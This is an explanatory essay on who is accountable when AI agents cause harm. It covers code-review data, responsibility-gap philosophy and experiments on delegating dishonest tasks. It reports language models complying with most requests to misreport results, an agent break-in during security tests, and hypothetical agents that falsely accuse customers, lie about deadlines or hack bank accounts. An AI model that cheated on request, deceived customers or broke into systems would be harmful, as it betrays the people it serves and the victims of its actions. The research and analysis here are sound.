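Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison found traces of it in his copy and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Few of their users can have known that their software depended on code no one had read in full. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the switch, which is a good sign about the checks but weak evidence about rare faults.

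### What happens to review

Bun may not be typical, since it was the work of an unusually skilled engineer with a new model. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary work at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after she began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Simply comparing eager users of AI with other developers would have been misleading, because the eager users were already more productive before they started.

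Average monthly output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the increase linked to AI is 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, and reviewers could not keep up. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of all changes at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

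Even so, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. A high merge rate means less once the reviewers are more lenient, and a revert happens only after somebody has noticed a fault, so neither figure would reflect a security hole that nobody has found yet.

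By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. For some AI-authored changes, only the developer who submitted the code could have read it, and the study's data could not show whether she did.

This company encouraged AI use and paid for as much as its engineers wanted, so other organisations may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* covers 224 organisations and finds that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI code. The heaviest users of agents had the lowest review rate, which fell below 30%, although only about half of their changes got a review even before agents were in use.

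Studies of open-source projects seem to disagree about how often changes go unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a human with AI closed without any explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Both could be right if a few busy projects account for most of the unreviewed changes, since the second figure counts each project once, whatever its size. Projects that sometimes skip review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they save their reviewers for riskier code. That is sensible up to a point, but passing tests that nobody has reviewed is weaker evidence that the code works.

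### Signing for code that nobody read

Under the Linux kernel's rule, a submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The review has to be finished by the time she signs, while taking responsibility is a promise about what she will do if something goes wrong. An engineer who has tested a million lines without reading them can honestly make that promise, but she can't honestly say she has reviewed them all.

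The promise is still useful because it names someone who has to explain the failure and help fix it. It also weakens the excuse that she didn't know what was in the code, because she knew that she didn't when she signed. If the code later does harm, whether she deserves blame depends on whether her tests were good enough for what the code was going to do. Code that picks the colours in a chart needs less checking than code that takes payments.

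She can also say who wrote the tests, and vouch that the code passed them and that nobody weakened them along the way. Sumner could say all of this about Bun, because its tests existed before the translation. A developer whose agent wrote both the code and the tests can say much less, because the agent may have built the same misunderstanding into both. And no one can vouch from tests alone that a program does nothing besides its job, because a malicious package can work as described and pass every test of that behavior while also stealing passwords.

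A signature alone doesn't show whether the signer read the code or only tested it. When the kernel's maintainers dropped the "Assisted-by" tag, they suggested that contributors use the cover letter, the note that accompanies a change, to explain how they made it. Projects that accept unread code could ask signers to add a line there about what they checked. If the line said "tested against the old version, read in part", anyone planning to use the code in a payment system would know to read the rest first.

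## If no human intended the harm, is anyone morally responsible?

An engineer who signs for code she hasn't read has at least promised to deal with what it does. Blame is harder to take on by signing something. Suppose the shop's refund agent accuses a customer of fraud, her bank freezes her account, and she misses a rent payment. Suppose also that the shop had tested the agent, limited its permissions sensibly and had no warning of anything like this. Many people would feel that somebody must be to blame, but there is a well-known argument that nobody is:

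1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it well enough.
2. No human has enough control over a learning machine, or enough foresight of what it will do.
3. The machine can't be morally responsible either.
4. So when a learning machine does harm that nobody intended, nobody is morally responsible for it.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, although those four lines don't quite establish one, because nobody is responsible when a storm flattens a house, and few people think somebody should be. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow people to assign and how much strong intuitions call for. He also reports a more exact test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a gap if a merely minimal agent does something,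 no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

A storm fails this test because it isn't even a minimal agent. The refund agent plausibly is one, and a clerk who reported a customer to her bank over four earlier refunds would be responsible for doing so. So whether the email leaves a responsibility gap depends on whether any human is responsible for it.

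### A vehicle, an elevator and a bomber

Matthias defends the premise about control with a second version of his Mars example, in which the vehicle steers itself and learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the ground and an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it uses these records to choose a route when it sees similar ground. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that she chose a suitable method and programmed it correctly, and that the vehicle based its choice partly on experience it gained on Mars, after she had handed it over.

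His other main example is an office tower whose elevators learn traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. They leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. It also could not have completed the learning at the factory, because the elevators have to adapt to changes in the building by trial and error. If a conference takes over a floor for a week, they have to learn to wait there, and afterwards learn to stop doing so. Matthias concludes that errors are a precondition of such a machine's learning, not merely a flaw in the product.

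Most AI agents don't learn in this way. The developer trains the language model first, and the numbers that determine its outputs usually stay fixed while an operator uses it. So Matthias's main reason for thinking people lose control doesn't directly apply to them. But he gives another reason that does. An autonomous agent works out of its creator's sight, so she may learn of a fault too late to intervene. OpenAI, for example, took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare break-in.

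Matthias considers the reply that people can predict learning machines statistically, and rejects it in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a particular elevator could still make an error, so the statistic doesn't help assign responsibility. He seems to reject the reply too quickly, since an error rate can still help the manufacturer decide whether to sell the system to a hospital.

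Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a different argument to reach a responsibility gap. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified its target correctly. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be put on trial.

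Sparrow argues that neither the programmers nor the officer who sent the aircraft can be held responsible. Calling an agent autonomous, he argues, means that its actions come from its own ends, so nobody else can be responsible for them. He also rules out holding the robot responsible, because nobody can punish it. In a passage quoted in Danaher (2017), *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, he objects that blaming the officer anyway would sometimes make the officer entirely responsible for actions the officer could not control. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines and wants moral practice and the law to adapt.

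Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that have ends of their own. He says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons, and that random behaviour does not make a machine autonomous. The refund agent pursues a goal the shop gave it. If it has no ends of its own, Sparrow's reasoning does not excuse the shop.

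The argument also has an internal difficulty, because the robot has to be autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not so autonomous that people could blame the robot. Sparrow places even very advanced machines in a "grey area" between systems whose behaviour others determine and full moral agents. But a machine in that grey area might still leave the officer partly responsible.

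### Choosing to take the risk

Some critics think the argument requires control at the wrong moment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but the chapter argues that she is responsible because she knew she might have a seizure, weighed that against her wish to drive, and got in.

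It treats a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, the same way. Neither can predict a particular accident, but the kinds of accident are limited and fairly obvious, and a user who doesn't know about them should have found out.

This reply fits some agent incidents well. When OpenAI resumed its ExploitGym tests on 7 July, it was like a driver who had already had one seizure that week. It didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to know that it was taking a risk.

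A defender of the gap can answer that the example depends on the driver having been reckless. Suppose she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had cleared her to drive. She would have taken a risk that most people accept, and it is much less obvious that she would deserve blame for the cyclist's injuries. According to the chapter, people who take a risk are responsible for that risk, but that isn't quite the same as being responsible for the injury. Two equally careful shops that run the same agent for a year take the same risk, even if by bad luck only one of them harms a customer.

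The chapter's other example, an officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier, seems to avoid this problem, because nearly everyone would blame the officer if the child killed civilians. But arming a child is wrong even if the child never fires a shot, whereas running a well-tested refund agent isn't wrong in itself.

The chapter also describes a case that gives the gap theorist some support. A soldier who shoots the wrong man with an ordinary pistol is fully responsible, or nearly so. If he relies on a drone to find the target, and a manufacturing fault leads it to identify the wrong man, most people would probably consider him less responsible, although he gave the order to fire. The chapter argues that he would keep some responsibility even if he handed over the whole decision, because he would have chosen to hand it over.

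Matthias would reply that people may have little real choice. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the system's purpose. Whoever installs it chooses the risk of frightening healthy patients, but the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. This argument doesn't apply to a shop that could have paid a clerk to read its agent's outgoing email.

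Another of Matthias's cases tests whether users can foresee the kinds of harm. Sony's AIBO was a robot dog that could learn. He imagines a later version that learns to save battery power by galloping and runs into a small child. The child's parents could hardly have guessed that the toy would start galloping for that reason. They might still have expected a moving robot to bump into a child, though perhaps not hard enough to injure him. How blameworthy the parents seem depends on how broadly one describes the harm.

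The chapter accepts that there may be a gap in moral responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Unforeseeable harms from AI agents should become rarer as operators read about more incidents.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, but divides responsibility among several people. He argues that the military chain of command makes it possible to work out who is responsible for what an autonomous robot does. This is easier for an army, which decides in advance who gives orders to whom. The shop, its model's developer and the company that wrote the scaffold have contracts with one another, but no common commander.

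### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Other replies question whether responsibility requires control. *Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility for something that another agent or process caused: accepting fault, taking on obligations, and carrying them out.

Suppose a small boy breaks a neighbour's window while his mother is watching him as closely as anyone reasonably could. She is not at fault. But she would normally go next door, apologise and offer to pay for the glass, and the neighbour would think less of her if she didn't.

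Goetze (2022) applies this idea to computing in a later paper that shares the title *Mind the Gap* with Gunkel's. He argues that computing professionals have an ethical duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even though they may not be to blame for the harms those systems cause. This explains why it would sound wrong for a developer to say only "the model did it", even if she had made no mistake. It also fits how open-source projects use signatures, since a signer can promise to help fix a fault she couldn't have known about.

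A defender of the gap can point out that Goetze agrees with him about blame. The customer might get an apology and help with her bank from people who did nothing wrong, but she still has no one to blame. It is also less clear who should apologise to her than in the boy's case, because he has one mother, while hundreds of people may have worked on a language model.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that armies could settle this through "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do.

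If a general signs a blank check, accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does, everyone knows whom to hold responsible, but he doesn't obviously deserve blame. Suppose the robot then bombs surrendering soldiers. People can fairly blame him for signing if that was unwise. If it was a reasonable decision, his punishment looks more like a consequence he agreed to accept. Still, a general who knew he would be punished might read the test reports more carefully before signing, and that would be a good reason to have such a rule even if he didn't deserve the punishment.

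### Everyone who had a duty to guard against it

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can sensibly ask her to explain her reasons for it. According to Kiener, she is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability because she need not have been at fault.

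Kiener illustrates it with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, although it can be short. The driver might say that he did his best to drive safely and could not have prevented the accident. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, the parents could blame him for that.

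Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, but couldn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. He did everything the duty required and a child still died, so he should now do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself and showing the parents that he takes their loss seriously.

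Kiener then imagines that software was driving the lorry. Engineers wrote the control algorithms, testers simulated unusual situations, and compliance officers checked the software against the standards. Designers decided how many alerts the user would see, and the user decided how closely to watch the road. On this view, if all of them had a duty to guard against collisions and contributed to this one, they are all answerable, and the family has too many people to ask.

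A defender of the gap will say that this answers a different question. Kiener himself accepts that the lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that he took due care. If ten people each truthfully show this, the family has ten explanations but nobody to blame. Kiener could accept this, because he doesn't define responsibility as blameworthiness. David Shoemaker, another philosopher, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On that view, the driver is not even answerable for the child's death.

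Kiener is probably right about the driver, and the point applies to operators. A shop that tells its customer only that "the AI made a mistake" gives her a second reason to complain. It is less clear that the duty extends as far as he needs. The driver was at the wheel, while a tester may have run her last simulation two years before the collision. If everyone whose work was necessary for a harm to happen caused it, then the people who built the road caused the collision too. They may also have had a duty to guard against accidents.

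### The ferry and the committee

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing.

On 6 March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and nobody had checked them. The designers hadn't fitted lights that might have alerted the captain. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to show how the problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap. Several people were responsible for the deaths, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and how much.

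Da Silva presents the same disaster, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, as a possible example of a gap. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts did not find individuals whose own faults seemed serious enough. Both descriptions could be right, because several people may each deserve some blame while their combined blame is still less than nearly 200 deaths seem to call for.

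Da Silva also reports another of Pettit's cases, in which a group makes a decision that every member opposes. Three employees have to decide whether to cut pay to finance a safety measure. The cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Suppose they vote like this:

| Member | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Supports the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
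| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The cut goes ahead |

Each member can point to her own consistent vote and deny responsibility for the cut.

AI agents could produce the same result. Suppose the shop uses three agents to check one another, and reports a customer to her bank only if a majority agrees on each of three points: that her refunds are frequent, that the pattern is suspicious, and that a bank would want to know. The shop could then send a report that none of the agents would have sent alone. A person at the shop chose that voting rule, so there is still someone to ask about the report. Finding that person would be harder if the agents belonged to three companies and nobody had designed how their decisions would combine.

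### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that people who debate "the" responsibility gap often have different problems in mind, and identifies at least four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An avoidable crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who can't explain her diagnosis to a patient because it came from an AI system |
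| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their actions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system when making decisions |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do so | Engineers or managers who consider only an AI system's technical benefits |

Matthias and Sparrow describe the gap in culpability. Large bureaucracies and companies can produce this gap without any AI, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't think learning machines created it. Learning machines make it worse by adding more participants and making the outcome harder to predict or explain.

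The response to the Medicare break-in did much to close the gap in public accountability but left the question of blame open. A minister tabled a timeline in parliament and a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon of OpenAI, so the public learned a good deal about who knew what and when. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define the public accountability gap in terms of public bodies, so the minister's timeline fits their definition better than Kwon's testimony does. But a reader of the whole timeline still might not be able to name a person who deserved blame for the break-in itself, as opposed to the late email about it. OpenAI's real-time monitoring may help with active responsibility in future tests, because staff who get an alarm can act on it, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, was to blame in June.

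The reverse can also happen. Suppose the shop's manager knew of two earlier false accusations and still let the agent email anyone. She would plainly be to blame for the next one, but she might not be able to tell the customer why the agent had singled her out.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons for caring about culpability. People who can easily escape blame have less incentive to be careful. Victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and some may look for a scapegoat.

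Da Silva objects to putting these four problems under one name. He notes that a rule requiring AI systems to be explainable might improve public accountability and still leave nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would not dispute that. They criticise "solutionism", the belief that some new technical or legal tool will be enough, and propose designing whole systems for meaningful human control because they think this can address several gaps together. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about whether the word "gap" makes the four problems look more alike than they are.

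### Could the machine be responsible?

The remaining premise is that the machine itself can't be morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends this premise for present systems by arguing that blame makes sense only if it can affect its target, mentally or physically. Present machines can't be affected in either way. Being able to be affected isn't enough for moral responsibility, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting argument against military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

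The chapter leaves open whether future machines could feel pain. It asks readers to imagine a scientist who gradually replaces a person's cells, over a month, with microchips that do exactly what the cells did. It is not obvious that the person would stop feeling pain at some point. This doesn't show that any machine will feel pain, and the chapter doesn't claim that it does.

In 2004, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. Johnson, by contrast, requires an agent to have mental states. But Floridi and Sanders separated moral agency from moral responsibility. They thought people may correct, disconnect or delete such a program, but that it isn't a fit target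 of blame. Deleting the refund agent, for example, might protect the next customer, but it would be strange to say the agent deserved it. Their view therefore does little to fill the gap in culpability.

Leibo and colleagues view personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something for practical reasons, and they prefer to avoid asking what an AI system really is. A society can give some parts without the others, so an AI agent could be open to sanctions without having the right to vote.

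Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies. Courts can therefore arrest the ship, and sell it or its cargo if the owner doesn't come forward and pay. They suggest that a court could similarly seize the money an AI agent uses to operate, or "arrest" its core software. For this, the agent would need a stable identity, which might come from an official register or a cryptographic address.

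Ships are better suited to this than AI agents. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, but people can copy software, and many agents own nothing. The threat of losing a ship also puts pressure on the owner, who will often pay to get it back. If a court seized the shop's refund agent, the shop could probably have another running the same day. If the owner is dead, there is nobody to put pressure on. The idea could work for an agent that holds substantial assets, but it would only compensate victims, without establishing that anyone was to blame.

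The main objection to making AI agents answerable is that it could protect companies. A developer might argue that customers should take their complaints to the agent. Leibo and colleagues intend this kind of personhood especially for agents that have no owner or whose owner can't be identified. That limits the danger, but it could also give a company a reason to make itself hard to identify.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, see the same danger in the way people talk about AI. They argue that agency is something people attribute to an AI system in a particular social setting, not something the system has to a greater or lesser degree. They draw partly on linguistic research on languages whose grammar marks some of these attributions. In such a language, the word for "boy" can have one ending when the boy throws a rock and another when he falls. English lets a speaker leave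 out who acted.

Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque neural network. The suspicion is reasonable, and it resembles the worry about scapegoats that led some people to say that operators must always answer for their tools. But the claim that a model is an agent could still be true even if it suits the company. Some differences between AI systems also don't depend on what people call them. For example, a model that can log in to a bank account can do more harm than one that can't.

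Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the problem to the conditions in which companies deploy AI agents. Agents already delete databases, advise patients and produce legal documents, all settings where people can't simply take back a wrong output, and existing laws and regulations are not adequate for them. On this view, lawmakers could do a good deal to improve accountability without first deciding whether an AI agent has a mind.

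### What blame is for

Some critics accept that there might be a gap but deny that it would matter much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers this as a fallback to its main argument. It considers two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing the wrong from recurring and showing respect for the victim, and suggests that people can often achieve both without blaming anyone. If a platform's software wrongly blocks a worker's account, a programmer may be able to fix the fault so that it doesn't happen again. When an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, a funeral can express the value of his life even if nobody is responsible for his death.

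Sparrow would find the funeral inadequate because he thinks a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. In his view, an army that kills people when no one can take responsibility for the decision treats its enemies like vermin. So he would object to the responsibility gap even if the weapon worked perfectly from then on.

The argument about prevention is stronger, but it assumes that someone will look for the fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would point out that people who can't be blamed have less reason to look. The threat of having to pay compensation or the wish to keep customers might motivate them just as well. Whether blame adds much to these pressures depends on how people and companies behave, and the answer could differ between a shop and an army.

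Several of the disagreements about the gap are also at least partly about facts. An operator's records may show whether she could have stopped her agent, and tests can show roughly how often similar agents cause that kind of harm. Engineers can investigate whether a simpler tool would have done the job, which bears on Matthias's claim that people can't do without learning machines. Better evidence could change whether a particular operator seems to have had enough control. It is harder to see what evidence would settle whether a machine has ends of its own.

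Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose the shop tested its refund agent properly and no reasonable precaution would have stopped the email to the bank. Someone who thinks people deserve blame only for failing to take care would say that nobody is to blame and that this leaves no gap in responsibility. Kiener would still expect the shop to answer to the customer, and Goetze would expect the agent's designers to take on obligations towards her. Someone who values blame mainly because it makes companies careful might still want to blame the shop as a warning to others, but would have to explain why that was fair to the shop.

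## How does delegation change what people ask for and whom they blame?

The shop in these examples wants its refund agent to treat customers honestly. Another shop might be happy for its agent to deny refunds the shop owes, as long as nobody there had to ask for that. The operator-intent account judges operators by what they intended, so it matters whether people who delegate have a clear intention and whether anyone else could discover it.

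### Ten rolls of a die

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task used in hundreds of studies. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results for a bonus of one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

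In the first experiment, 597 people in the US either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | Stated what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
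| Program with a general goal | Set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty rates were about the same.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write down a false number. That would explain why honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer, but not why it fell by 20 points when people wrote explicit rules, which required them to spell out every lie. The researchers had not expected the 20-point drop. They also asked participants about guilt and similar feelings, but found no clear pattern.

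The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce, because only one end of the dial counted as honest and a person who set it at random would land there one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. Some people may have seen a middle setting as a sensible compromise rather than a decision to lie. The main results held when the researchers compared the number of points reported and when they changed the labels on the dial, but neither check shows what participants were thinking.

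Also, nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying, and there was no obvious victim. A shop could save far more by cheating its customers, but it could also lose them, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often shops would cheat.

### Instructions in ordinary words

Operators usually instruct AI agents in words. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine, then stated what they had wanted each agent to report. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions were requests to cheat, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

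Outside readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest. Some readers may have misunderstood, but their judgments would also differ from the writers' stated intentions if some writers had hinted at cheating and later denied wanting it.

Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for matching what the writer wanted. Many still reported the true rolls when the writer wanted ten sixes. In this experiment and a later one about tax, people complied with about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. Four language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Ending the user's instructions with a sentence that forbade misreporting reduced cheating the most, but an operator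 who wants her agent to cheat has no reason to add it.

In the tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. This time they did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a person to declare 85.0%. Outside readers saw no difference between the two sets of instructions. So there is only weak evidence that people make more dishonest requests of machines than of other people, and much stronger evidence that machines comply more readily.

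Delegation can make people behave better or worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it can make them behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to choose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

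### What a vague goal hides

Suppose a shop owner tells her agent to keep refund costs as low as it can, and the agent starts falsely telling customers that they have missed the deadline. The owner may have hoped for something like this. She may have suspected it and avoided finding out, a state of mind for which criminal law has its own rules. Or she may never have thought of it. Her instruction and her savings would be the same in all three cases.

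Delegating to an AI agent poses a serious problem for the operator-intent account, because an operator can benefit from a wrong without ever asking for it, and perhaps without quite deciding on it. If she had employed a clerk, he might have refused to lie for her, and she would then have had to drop the idea or ask for it more plainly. When an agent complies at once, she never faces that choice, which would have tested what she wanted.

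It seems fairer to ask whether the owner was careless in not setting a limit than to blame her for intending low costs by any means. Blaming her for that intention treats an owner who never thought about lying as if she had wanted it. What she did after giving the instruction can also be evidence of what she wanted. If she read ten complaints about false deadlines and left the instruction unchanged, it becomes hard to believe that she didn't want the result.

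### Whom people blame when the goal was vague

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people from the UK and the US to judge an invented case in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Each person read one of three versions, then rated the user and the AI separately for blame from 0 to 100.

| Version | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
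|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

By psychologists' usual standards, the gap between user and AI is large in the first version (a standardised effect of 0.96) and moderate in the other two (0.48 and 0.44).

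People blamed the user 37 points less when her instruction left out the hacking. That is mostly reasonable, because in the second version she had asked for something innocent. But a user who hoped the AI would steal, and was careful to say only "make money", would be indistinguishable from her. If people judge real cases the same way, vague instructions make it easier to ask for wrongdoing and also reduce the blame afterwards.

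The ratings only partly fit the operator-intent account. A user who meant no harm still got a score of nearly 50, and that score hardly changed when the AI had also chosen the goal. People seem to assign some blame to a user just for using the system.

People also blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same choice. In another experiment, the AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants rated that person's blame at about 94, compared with about 74 for the AI when it made the same decision.

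### Drivers and automated cars

Experiments on automated cars have found that blame shifts the other way, towards the human. Awad and Levine (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. In some versions, one driver was a human and the other a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility.

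When the main driver failed to swerve and the backup failed to correct the error, people blamed the human more. The difference varied a lot between studies.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1: online sample | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2: online sample | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3: the car must hit one person or five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4: the crash appears as a news story | 375 | 10.7 points |
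| 5: news story, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The last study is the best guide to American opinion, and 2.6 points is a small difference, although unlikely to be due to chance. The third study's result is less certain than the others. In an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) estimated a difference of 2.3 points in that study and treated it as no effect.

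People also seemed to blame the machine less when a human shared the driving. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human, although it had made the same mistake. Awad and Levine sometimes asked about the car and sometimes about the company that designed it, and counted both as the machine's side. They worry that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers.

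### The person closest to the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes real accidents in which the person nearest to an automated system took the blame for its failure, although they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that the valve was shut. The control room also had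 no direct gauge for the cooling water, so staff had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described wider failings at the plant but wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the staff made it worse. She objects that the blame fell on them even though managers had known about the clogged filters for weeks and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests, and someone else had designed the control room.

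In the sense that matters for AI agents, the reactor's operator was the company that set it to work, not the people in the control room. An AI agent's operator can put an employee in the same position as those people. Suppose the shop makes a clerk approve all 900 emails its agent writes each day. He can't check them properly, and he approves one that accuses a customer of fraud. People may then blame him instead of the manager who decided how many emails he had to read.

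### When people blame the machine

People can also shift blame from a company to its AI, a danger that Timaite and Castelle and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) both warn about. An earlier experiment, summarised by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), provides some evidence for this. People who read that an AI had committed a moral violation thought worse of the AI's conduct, but not of the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

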